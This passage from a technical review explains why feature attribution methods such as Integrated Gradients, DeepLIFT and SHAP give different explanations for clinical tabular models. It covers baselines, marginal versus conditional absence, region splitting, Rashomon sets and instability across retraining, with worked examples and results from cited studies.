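| Prediction-sensitive | gradient, SmoothGrad | none, only the slope at the patient |
| Fixed-reference | gradient times input, LRP | usually zero, built into the formula |
| Reference-based | IG, DeepLIFT | one baseline of the analyst's choice |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients | many rows from the data |

To illustrate the differences, they simulated an outcome equal to X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, where X1 averages 0 and X2 averages 2, and trained a ReLU network on 2,000 rows. If the network has learned the formula, then for a person with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2.5, IG gives these two features scores of 1 and 2.5 with a zero baseline but 1 and 0.5 with a mean baseline, which reverses their ranking.

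When a feature's effect is linear, changing the baseline adds the same constant to its score for every person. The X2 scores under the two baselines therefore correlate perfectly across people, but the ranking of features for one person can change. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in a network trained on COMPAS, the criminal defendant dataset that Krishna and colleagues used. Apart from the plain gradient methods, the attribution methods gave highly correlated scores for the same feature across defendants but often ranked the features differently for a single defendant.

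Their main experiments test whether attributions follow the true effects. Each simulated dataset had 12 independent features whose separate effects add up to the outcome. Numerical features had linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effects, and categorical features had 4 or 12 levels. For each feature, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between its true effects and its attributions on 1,000 test rows, then averaged the results over 200 repetitions. Constant shifts and changes of scale do not affect this correlation, so a method that measures the same effect from a different starting point scores just as well.

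In the first experiment, the researchers compared z-score scaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, with no scaling and with dividing each column by its largest absolute value. A baseline of zero represents the average person only with z-score scaling.

With z-scores and the usual ways of encoding categories, most methods tracked the true effects well and agreed with each other. The exceptions were the gradient methods and a version of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions differently. Gradient times input and ordinary LRP also had trouble with nonlinear effects. With the other two scalings, the methods that used a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex. Switching to a mean baseline restored the accuracy and stability of IG and DeepLIFT. In an exactly additive model, changing the IG baseline would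 only shift each feature's scores, so the decline with a zero baseline probably came from parts of the input space where the fitted networks were not additive.

The researchers also compared four encodings for categorical features. Label encoding uses integer codes, like those for chest pain type in the heart disease data. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, dummy encoding leaves out one of those columns, and binary encoding writes the category's number in binary digits. Label encoding made the zero-baseline methods worse, and a mean baseline again corrected this. The networks also performed worse with label encoding. With 12 categories, they explained 37% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 48% with one-hot encoding.

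A second experiment mixed weak, medium and strong effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Reference-based and Shapley-based methods identified the effects in every setting, and did so more accurately when the effects were stronger. Shapley-based methods did somewhat better on the weak and medium effects. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, and DeepSHAP built on it, did especially well on binary and categorical features. A lower correlation for weak effects isn't necessarily caused by the attribution method, because weak effects are also harder for the network to learn.

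The gradient's scores were about as accurate as guesses at how much numerical features contributed, and they correlated negatively with the effects of binary features. But the gradient did very well in a third experiment, where the task was to use the sizes of the scores to find which 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. A linear effect has the same slope for everyone, so the gradient shows that a feature matters but not how much it contributed for a particular person.

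IG and DeepLIFT had the opposite problem. With a mean baseline, they were clearly worse than the Shapley-based methods at finding the relevant features, even though they had matched those methods almost exactly in the earlier experiments. If a person has an average value on an important feature, that feature gets a score near zero and can drop out of the person's top 10. DeepSHAP with RevealCancel was the most reliable method in this test.

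Koenen and Wright conclude that "the disagreement is mainly caused by different baselines". Their evidence is convincing for the additive data they simulated, but they did not test other likely causes. As they acknowledge, their features were uncorrelated and did not interact, and they used only dense feed-forward networks. Feng and colleagues had already shown that IG and Shapley values coincide on smooth additive models with a shared baseline, so little other than the baseline could make these two methods differ on such data. Patient tables contain correlated columns and interactions, which *GRANITE* identifies as the two main sources of disagreement.

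### Zero, average and healthy patients

Health researchers use different baselines. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) uses zero for every input. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, uses a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that marks empty places in a record. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses the average patient for a prostate cancer table, on the grounds that a patient without any information makes little sense.

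In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first empirical comparison of common baselines on tabular data. They found that the baseline can have a "dramatic impact" on attribution quality.

The average patient is a better baseline than a row of zeros in raw units, but it is not neutral. Patients in an intensive care database are seriously ill on average, so a moderately raised lactate may be typical there. With a mean baseline, it would then get a score near zero, even though it would worry a family doctor.

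*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a healthy version of the same patient as the baseline. One reason is that a standard baseline can accidentally match the signs of disease. In some disorders of the oesophagus, for example, the normal pressure waves are absent. A baseline of zeros has no pressure waves either, so IG gives a score of zero to the part of the recording that shows the illness.

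The same thing can happen in a table when a low value is the warning sign. Suppose a patient in the two-feature network has a lactate of 4 and produces no urine, so the input is (4, 0) and the output is 3. With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives (3, 0), and urine output seems irrelevant. With a healthier baseline of (1, 2), the output still rises from 0 to 3, but IG gives (1.8, 1.2), which attributes 40% of the increase to urine output.

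Geiger and colleagues say a good baseline should contain little evidence of the disease according to the model, be medically plausible, and be close to the actual patient. They prove that with a perfect baseline, IG would give nonzero scores only to the features that differ because of the disease. For an imperfect baseline, they prove an upper limit on the error, and this limit shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the perfect one. This doesn't guarantee that the closer of two baselines will give the better explanation.

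They tested the idea on three sets of medical images, using generative models to produce the healthy versions, and found that the attributions were more faithful and medically relevant than those from standard baselines. There is less evidence for tabular data. According to Geiger and colleagues, Duell and colleagues had already combined IG with such baselines on tabular medical records, but had not compared them with other baselines.

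A healthy baseline also changes what the scores mean. If the healthy version of a 75-year-old patient is also 75, age gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. If the baseline is the average patient instead, age could get the highest score. A doctor who wants to know what is wrong with this patient may prefer the healthy baseline, but someone checking whether the model relies too heavily on age needs the average one.

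### Categories and filled-in values

One-hot columns make a zero baseline particularly hard to interpret, because a row of zeros belongs to no category. Suppose a feature's three categories contain 20%, 30% and 50% of patients, and a logistic regression adds 0, 0.5 and 1 to their logits. With a zero baseline, the feature gets an attribution of 1 for a patient in the third category. With the mean baseline (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the three columns get 0, −0.15 and 0.5 for the same patient, which add up to 0.35 for the feature.

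The score of 1 depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. If the analyst subtracts 1 from all three weights and adds 1 to the intercept, the predicted risks stay the same, because every real patient belongs to exactly one category. But the patient's score with a zero baseline falls from 1 to 0. With the mean baseline, the individual column scores change to 0.2, 0.15 and 0, but their sum is still 0.35. This is a good reason to use a mean baseline and add up the column scores, as Koenen and Wright did for each categorical feature.

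A mean baseline causes its own problem with missing laboratory values. If an analyst fills in a missing lactate value with the column's mean and then runs IG with a mean baseline, lactate gets a score of exactly zero because the patient's value equals the baseline's. DeepLIFT and fixed-baseline Shapley values also give zero.

If a missing lactate value is filled in with the average, and the baseline is also the average, lactate gets an attribution of zero no matter how heavily the model relies on it. A reader could easily conclude that the model ignores lactate. A measured lactate that happens to be average also gets zero, so the chart looks the same whether the laboratory reported an ordinary result or nobody ordered the test.

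Averaging over many baseline rows does not always help. In a linear model, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the average score is zero again. In a nonlinear model, the score will usually differ from zero, but it is still the score of a value that the analyst filled in. With a baseline of zero in raw units, that score would reflect the entire difference between no lactate and an average amount.

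### Impossible patients

Even if the patient and the baseline are both realistic, rows that combine their values may not be. Suppose the baseline has a blood pressure of 120/80 and the patient, who is in shock, has 70/40. The first number is the systolic pressure, the peak during a heartbeat, and the second is the diastolic pressure, the lowest point. Shapley values use combined rows, including one with the patient's systolic pressure and the baseline's diastolic pressure. That row has a blood pressure of 70/80, which is impossible because the peak can't be lower than the lowest point.

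IG avoids this combination because both pressures fall together along its straight line, for example to 95/60 at the halfway point. But the line also passes between categories. If the baseline is a woman and the patient is a man, the halfway point has 0.5 in the sex column. The training data contained no such people, so the network's output there can be almost anything, and IG still includes that point in its average.

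Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, use simulated functions of two features to show a related problem. They placed a bump in the function far from the input they were explaining and moved it around a circle. The IG scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input, although the function near the input stayed the same. Murphy and Shrestha call these effects "shadows".

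Their alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces the single moving point with a distribution that gradually narrows around the patient:

1. At the start, the method draws each feature's value almost at random from the values in the data.
2. It then gives more and more weight to values close to the patient's own, narrowing all the features at matched rates.
3. At each step, it estimates the model's average output over the rows it has drawn, and how much narrowing each feature's distribution changes that average.
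4. A feature's score is the sum of its changes over all the steps.

The scores add up to the total change in the average output. This differs slightly from ordinary completeness because the final distribution still includes some values close to the patient's. The method only uses values that occur in the data, so it never gives the model a value of 0.5 for sex. It also doesn't need the model's gradient, so it can explain boosted trees.

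Murphy and Shrestha tested it on neural networks for three non-medical tables. In one test, they added features to a baseline row from the most positive score to the most negative, and then in reverse. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means that the signs and order of the scores predict the model's behaviour better. In another test, they measured how much the scores change when the inputs change slightly.

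| Table | Gap: IG | Gap: KernelSHAP | Gap: Reveal-IG | Instability: IG | Instability: KernelSHAP | Instability: Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| California housing | 2.23 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Wine quality | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Reveal-IG was at least twice as stable as IG on all three datasets, but its advantage was less clear on other measures. KernelSHAP had the largest gap on every dataset, and IG slightly beat Reveal-IG on the housing data. In two further tests, which kept or replaced the top fifth of the features, Reveal-IG was clearly better than IG only on the bicycle data.

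Reveal-IG is more stable but much slower. On the bicycle data, each explanation took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG, KernelSHAP or LIME. At 1.5 seconds each, explanations for 100,000 patients would take about 42 hours. Reveal-IG avoids half-categories, but because it draws each feature independently, it can still produce an impossible blood pressure such as 70/80.

### Marginal and conditional absence

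To avoid impossible combinations, a method has to take account of the relationships between features when it replaces one. With marginal absence, it draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the values it already knows. With conditional absence, it draws them from people who match the patient on the known features. For a set S of known features, the two versions of the average output are

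marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where x_S contains the patient's known values, capital letters stand for values that vary across the population, and E is an average over it. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose x1 is systolic pressure and x2 is mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model is f = x1, which does not use mean arterial pressure. The patient's values are (2, 2), two standard deviations above average on both measures.

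| Known features | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| systolic pressure | 2 | 2 |
| mean arterial pressure | 0 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The only difference is in the third row. If we know only that the patient's mean arterial pressure is 2, our best guess for the systolic pressure is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the expected output is also 1.8. With marginal absence, the Shapley values are (2, 0). With conditional absence, systolic pressure adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 1.1. Mean arterial pressure adds 1.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.9.

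One chart of the model could therefore give mean arterial pressure no credit, while another chart of the same model gives it almost half. If another model used only mean arterial pressure, the marginal scores would change to (0, 2), but the conditional scores would change only to (0.9, 1.1). The marginal scores depend strongly on which of the two columns a model uses, while the conditional scores mostly reflect the information the columns share.

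IG, DeepLIFT and fixed-baseline Shapley values are close to the marginal approach because they also replace each feature without regard to the others. All of them would give mean arterial pressure a score of zero here. IG and a conditional version of SHAP would then disagree substantially, even though the model is linear and has no interactions.

### True to the model or true to the data

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional absence but used marginal absence as a practical approximation. This started a debate over whether the approximation was a flaw.

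In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S, should be the prediction we would expect if we knew only those features. Known features often tell us something about the unknown ones, and they warn that explanations that ignore this "might be very wrong", even for a linear model. Their version of KernelSHAP therefore estimates the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. It gave more accurate Shapley values in their simulations, but they measured accuracy against Shapley values based on this same conditional definition, so the results cannot show that the definition is the right one.

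Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a causal argument to reach the opposite conclusion in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish between a patient's real characteristics and the numbers entered into the algorithm. The real characteristics may influence each other, but the entered numbers only influence the output. We can therefore change one number and leave the others alone, even if no real patient could change that way. The marginal average gives the effect of this intervention. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already correct, and attempts to improve it were a mistake.

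They support this with an example like the one above, in which two yes/no features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. With conditional absence, both features get the same Shapley value, so a nonzero score doesn't show that the model uses a feature. This is a serious objection if the aim is to learn which columns a hospital's model depends on.

The usual reply is that marginal absence requires running the model on impossible patients. Janzing and colleagues are right that the model still produces an output for them, and that this output depends only on the numbers entered. But if a network gives erratic outputs for a blood pressure of 70/80, those outputs will affect the marginal scores, even though they would never affect a real patient.

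Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each approach is right for a different purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal score for BMI was zero. With conditional absence, BMI got some of the credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use, so including it lowered the other features' scores.

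Conditional scores can be useful when a hospital deliberately leaves out a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, because they can show whether the remaining columns carry the same information. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also detect such substitutes.

They also ran two experiments to show when each approach works better. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to 10 of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the mathematics, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change in output from setting it to its average.

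The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because a gene the model left out could still get credit through its correlation with one the model used.

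However, an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, achieved a similar improvement with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. The conditional calculation also assumed that the features were normally distributed, which would be a poor assumption for a hospital table with many categorical features and filled-in missing values.

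Marginal absence is the better choice for auditing a risk model, because it assigns no attribution to columns the model doesn't use. Conditional absence is more useful for exploring which measurements carry information about an outcome. If the two approaches give very different scores for the same patient, the likely reason is that some columns are correlated.

### Splitting patients into regions

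An analyst can use *GRANITE* to look for regions where two explanation methods agree, instead of choosing between them. One of its examples is the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x1 averages zero and x2 is equally likely to be −1 or 1. A method that measures the effect of x1 alone, averaged over x2, gives x1 a score of zero because the positive and negative effects cancel, while a method that counts the whole interaction gives it 3·x1·x2. Among people with x2 = 1, the first term is 3·x1, and both methods give x1 that score.

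The same approach works for correlated features. Marginal and conditional absence give x4 different scores here because x4 tends to be higher when x3 is 1 than when it is −1. Among people with the same x3, this correlation disappears and the two scores for x4 match.

The algorithm grows a decision tree that tries to reduce disagreement:

1. Take a sample of about 1,000 rows. For every feature and every pair of rows, calculate the model's output with that feature's value from one row and all the other values from the other row.
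2. Use these outputs to calculate both explanations and the total difference between them.
3. Try up to 40 bins for each feature's possible cut-offs, recalculate the explanations on each side of every cut-off, and choose the split that leaves the least disagreement.
4. Repeat this within each new region until the tree reaches its maximum depth, the region is too small, or little disagreement is left.
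5. Work back up the tree and remove splits that do not reduce disagreement enough to justify an extra region.

The researchers' main test used bicycle rental data. The table below shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained on test data, averaged over five random seeds.

| Source of disagreement | Model | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
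| Interactions | boosted trees | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Interactions | neural network | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| Marginal or conditional absence | boosted trees | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Marginal or conditional absence | neural network | 37 | 15 | 11 |

A single split therefore removed at least about two-thirds of the disagreement. These figures compare curves that show how the predicted number of rentals changes with one feature. The researchers did not test IG or DeepLIFT, so it is unclear how much the regions would help with those methods.

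The methods agree partly because *GRANITE* moves information out of the chart and into the definition of the regions. The rental data has a working-day column that can be worked out from the day of the week and the list of holidays. Permutation importance ranked this column second, while a conditional version gave it no importance because the other two columns contain the same information. After *GRANITE* split the data partly by working day, both methods gave the column no importance within the regions. The model still depended on it, but a reader would learn this only from the splits. A hospital table with systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure has a similar redundancy, since clinicians often estimate the last from the first two.

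The researchers also applied the algorithm to a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and 10 features, where the outcome was disease progression after one year. Across all patients, BMI and blood pressure together were slightly more important than the six blood tests. Among patients with a low BMI, the blood tests were by far the most important group. Some of that change is expected, because BMI varies less among patients who all have a low BMI.

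Each region also has its own comparison group. A patient with a low BMI is compared with other low-BMI patients instead of everyone in the table, so agreement improves partly because the comparison is narrower.

The calculations are manageable for moderate tables. With 1,000 rows and 30 features, the first step requires 30 million model outputs, which took at most 10 seconds with the simple models in the researchers' speed tests. But memory use grows with the square of the number of rows, so the algorithm works on a sample. It works best when effects change abruptly. If a risk rises smoothly with age, the algorithm may need many regions, and eight regions with eight features already produce 64 curves to read. Small clinical datasets also limit the number of regions, since dividing the 354 training patients in the diabetes table into eight regions would leave an average of only 44 in each.

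## Why similar models give different attributions

Two explanations can use the same method, baseline and treatment of absent features and still differ because they describe different models. This happens easily with patient tables, since many models can fit the same table about equally well while using its columns differently.

### One table, many good models

Suppose two standardised columns, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.9, as two blood pressure measurements might. The outcome is x1 + x2 plus random noise with a variance of 4. Here are three linear models an analyst could end up with:

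| Model | Mean squared error | Prediction for a patient at (2, 2) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 4.0 | 4 | (2, 2) |
| 2·x1 | 4.2 | 4 | (4, 0) |
| 2·x2 | 4.2 | 4 | (0, 4) |

The attributions compare the patient with the average patient. IG, DeepLIFT and fixed-baseline Shapley values agree on each row because the models are linear, so the differences between rows come entirely from the models.

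One column can replace the other with little loss of accuracy because x1 + x2 and 2·x1 differ only by x1 − x2, which is close to zero for most patients. This difference has a variance of 0.2, so the replacement raises the error from 4 to 4.2. If the columns were uncorrelated, the error would rise to 6. A test set of 100 patients could not reliably show which model is better, because the 0.2 difference in error would have a standard error of about 0.18.

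The Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given class whose error is at most some limit ε. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For linear models, according to Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, the set is an ellipsoid:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ ε − error(ŵ)

Here w is a model's list of weights, ŵ is the best-fitting list, and Σ is the correlation matrix if the columns are standardised. In the example, moving δ of weight from one column to the other adds 0.2δ² to the error, while adding δ to both weights adds 3.8δ². The data therefore determine the total weight of the two columns much better than how that total is split between them.

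Neural networks have the same problem. Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on the same simulated task with four features, two of them correlated at 0.75. All five were accurate, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 for an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91. For one chosen input, four networks gave x2 a higher SHAP score than x1, and the fifth gave x1 the higher score. The fifth had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to dismiss it. x1 and x2 play the same role in the formula that generated the data, and both should have a score of about 4.5.

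### Retraining on six health and biology tasks

In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) measured how retraining a network changes its SHAP explanations on four datasets. For each task, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, and ten more with the same seed but a different order of training patients. They kept the architecture and the split between training and test data the same.

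Their consistency score comes from Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, an earlier study of image models. For each pair of networks, a logistic regression receives a list of SHAP scores and guesses which network it came from. If A is the accuracy of these guesses, then

consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |A − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 when the guesses are no better than a coin toss and 0 when they are perfect. On the six tasks, it ranged from 0.59 for classifying patients by HbA1c to 0.02 for predicting death in MIMIC-IV. A score of 0.02 means the logistic regression identified the right network about 99% of the time.

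This score does not measure rank agreement. If one network always gave lactate 0.30 and age 0.20, and another always gave them 0.32 and 0.18, the logistic regression would identify the network every time and consistency would be 0, even though both networks rank lactate above age. Consistency could also be 1 when the networks disagree about individual patients. If they gave the same collection of scores but to different patients, the logistic regression could not separate them. The MIMIC-IV result therefore shows that retraining changed the scores recognisably, but not how often the top features changed. In the Australian ward data, signs were much more stable for the top feature than across the whole table.

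The 2021 study suggests that randomness in training is part of the cause. Networks for recognising handwritten digits mostly had a consistency below 0.1, while support vector machines reached 0.94. The training problem for a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the data hardly affect the result.

### An ensemble trained for consistency

Watson and colleagues then tried to make explanations more consistent by training ten networks together and averaging their predictions. A small additional network, the discriminator, tries to identify which of the ten produced a given list of SHAP scores. The ten networks minimise

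prediction error − β × discriminator error

so they benefit from being accurate and from having explanations that the discriminator can't tell apart. The discriminator and the ten networks train in alternate rounds. The researchers set β to 0.1.

The table compares single networks with these ensembles, again over repeated training runs. Performance is accuracy, except for the HbA1c level and MIMIC-IV. For the HbA1c level, it is the share of variance explained. For MIMIC-IV, it is the percentage chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived.

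| Task | Consistency, single network | Consistency, ensemble | Performance, single network | Performance, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumour | 0.123 | 0.445 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Raised HbA1c | 0.586 | 0.937 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| HbA1c level | 0.527 | 0.600 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.024 | 0.101 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| Type of DNA | 0.343 | 0.556 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Kingdom of an organism | 0.222 | 0.294 | 85.3 | 89.1 |

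Consistency improved on every task. The largest relative gain was on MIMIC-IV, where it quadrupled to 0.101, but at that score the logistic regression still identified the right ensemble about 95% of the time. A second measure, based on the overlap between distributions of scores, rose only from 0.155 to 0.179. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that consistency remains low on some tasks.

A simpler technique, averaging a single network's weights from ten late points in training, did better on MIMIC-IV, with a consistency of 0.153. Combining this kind of averaging with the new ensemble gave 0.295, the highest value for that task. On the HbA1c classification, however, the same combination reduced consistency from 0.937 to 0.018.

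The ensemble also lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on the HbA1c classification. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks kept an accuracy of 83.2%, so the loss came from the consistency training and not from averaging. A hospital would probably not accept that large a loss for steadier charts.

### Attention and class balance

Yadav and Subbian (2025) found similar instability on a larger scale in *When Attention Fails*, a study of clinical time series. They trained 1,000 versions of one recurrent network with attention, each from different random starting weights, to predict death and classify how ill patients were. The attention weights for the same patient varied substantially between versions and did not consistently highlight the same measurements at the same times.

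Attention weights are part of a network's internal calculation and do not have to add up to a change in its output. Two networks could compute the same function with different attention weights, so variation in those weights doesn't show that IG or SHAP scores would vary as much. It is still good evidence against presenting attention weights as a patient's risk factors. Reynolds and Pan provide more direct evidence about IG: when they retrained genomic networks, a typical variant's score varied considerably.

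The selection of training patients also matters. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) used UK primary-care records of 1.4 million patients, about 0.6% of whom had lung cancer. They drew training sets of 13,460 patients, with the share of cancer cases ranging from 50% down to the original 0.6%, and trained boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network on each. For 100 test patients, they compared each model's top ten SHAP and LIME features with those of the same type of model trained on the balanced set.

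The rankings became less similar as cancer cases became rarer. With the original share of cases, rank agreement with the balanced model was below 10% for all three types of model and both methods. The paper's version of rank agreement divides by the number of distinct features across the two lists. With 27 features, random rankings would score about 2%.

However, the models also differed in how much information they had about cancer, because the most imbalanced training set had only 82 cancer cases and the balanced one had 6,730. With the most imbalanced set, the boosted trees and the neural network also predicted less well. The random forest still distinguished cases from non-cases well, but its rankings changed just as drastically, so poorer prediction does not fully explain the changes. Comparing two balanced models trained on different random samples would have helped, because some of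 the disagreement may come from sampling alone.

Some of the change in the scores is a change of scale. For one patient with lung cancer, the SHAP score for smoking fell from 0.16 in the balanced boosted-tree model to 0.05 in the imbalanced one. The imbalanced model predicted a lower risk, so by completeness its scores had a smaller total. In a correctly specified logistic regression, removing non-cases at random changes only the intercept, and attributions on the logit scale stay the same. Comparing explanations in logits would therefore remove part of the effect.

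But the models also learned different relationships. The average predicted risk rose steadily with age in the balanced boosted trees, but went up and down erratically in the imbalanced version. The attributions for age should therefore differ between the two models.

### Agreement within and across model classes

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) is the largest comparison of model classes. It covers 24 datasets, three of them medical (diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease), and five models: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosted-tree program), a random forest and logistic regression. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, the study kept the test rows that all five models put in the same class and calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of every pair of models.

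This produced 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of them the correlation was below 0.5, and in 18.0% it was below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The share below 0.5 ranged from 12% on banknote measurements with four features to 61% on text data with 856, so the 35.4% is not a good estimate for any particular hospital table.

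A smaller experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Model class clearly matters for trees and linear models. For neural networks, retraining causes nearly as much disagreement between attributions as switching to another model class. Thackshanaramana calls this a limitation of using model class to explain the disagreement.

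In the study's central experiment, two XGBoost models trained on identical data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed normally produces the same model again. The perfect correlation therefore doesn't show how much retraining matters.

The study also calculated SHAP differently for each model class, using TreeSHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Common software settings for the two differ in how they handle absent features and whether they explain probabilities or logits. On five datasets where LIME explained every model, the average correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression, a gap of 0.078. The gap for SHAP on all the data was 0.261. Some of this larger gap may come from the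 SHAP calculations rather than from what the models learned.

### Equal labels and equal functions

Thackshanaramana calls two models prediction-equivalent if they give every row in the data the same label, such as high or low risk. The five models in the experiments did not meet this condition. On average, they all agreed on only 68% of test rows, and the study used just those rows. Even on a row where all five agreed, one model could have predicted a risk of 55% and another 95%. With a baseline risk of 30%, the first model's scores would have to add up to 25 percentage points and the second's to 65.

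Models can give the same label to every possible patient and still be quite different. Suppose a is 1 if a patient has high lactate and b is 1 if the patient has low blood pressure, and consider two logistic regressions:

| Patient | Model A: −3.5 + 3a + b | Model B: −3.5 + a + 3b |
|---|---|---|
| neither sign | 3% | 3% |
| high lactate only | 38% | 8% |
| low blood pressure only | 8% | 38% |
| both signs | 62% | 62% |

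With a threshold of 50%, both models classify only the last patient as high-risk. Compared with someone who has neither sign, that patient's attributions are 3 logits for lactate and 1 for the other sign under model A, and the reverse under model B. The rankings are opposite, but both are correct because model A depends more on lactate than model B does. Both models also belong to the same class.

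This example exposes a problem in the study's theorem. It states that if the true relationship contains an interaction, two tree models with equal predictions will always agree more, on average, than a tree model and a linear model with equal predictions, no matter how much data there is. The proof has two main steps:

1. Two tree models whose labels match on more and more data end up with the same SHAP scores, because SHAP depends only on a model's prediction function.
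2. A linear model cannot represent an interaction, so its SHAP scores remain different from those of a tree.

The first step fails because models A and B show that matching labels are not enough to make SHAP scores match. Nothing in that step is specific to trees, so if it held, it would also apply to a tree and a linear model with matching labels, and the gap would disappear.

It is still true that flexible models that converge to the same probabilities will converge to the same SHAP scores, while a linear model that can't fit those probabilities will have different scores. But this gap in scores is between models that make different predictions. It can also occur without an interaction, contrary to the theorem. For example, if both low and high body temperature raise the risk, a tree can learn this but a linear model of temperature can't.

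Two models can give every real patient the same probability and still have different attributions. If columns x1 and x2 always have the same value, a model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 agree on every patient. But when absent features are filled in from their marginal distribution, all of each model's attribution goes to the column it uses.

### Orderings that all good models share

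Analysts can check how stable an explanation is across several candidate models. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of models for each patient. A fifth model had an 89% chance of agreeing with the other four when their average was above 0.7, and a 34% chance when it was below 0.5. These thresholds came from the same datasets used to test them, so they may not suit a new hospital table.

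Laberge and colleagues propose a stricter approach, which is to report only what every model in the Rashomon set agrees on:

1. Choose how much error is acceptable.
2. For each feature, find the lowest and highest attribution that any acceptable model gives it. Leave the feature out if the models disagree on its sign.
3. For each remaining pair, state that one feature is more important only if every acceptable model ranks it higher.

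Ranking one feature above another only when all the models agree gives a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. Unanimity is necessary because majority votes can form a cycle. For example, one majority of models could rank age above lactate, another lactate above pulse, and a third pulse above age.

The method does not need to train every model. For linear models, a formula gives the lowest and highest attribution on the ellipsoid. For random forests, the researchers trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest that could be made from a large enough subset. They applied this to US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. With an error limit of 17%, about three percentage points above the best test error, the method kept roughly 54% of the statements that a single model would have produced. This is encouraging, because requiring every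 model to agree could have left almost none.

Strongly correlated columns remain difficult. In the example with x1 and x2, if the acceptable error is 4.2, either column's score for the patient at (2, 2) can be anywhere from about −0.05 to 4.05. Each score is positive in some good models and negative in others, so the method would leave out both columns. But the sum of the two scores is between about 3.1 and 4.9 in every good model, so an analyst who grouped the columns could report that together they have a large positive attribution. In their house-price example, Laberge and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only one column from each highly correlated pair.

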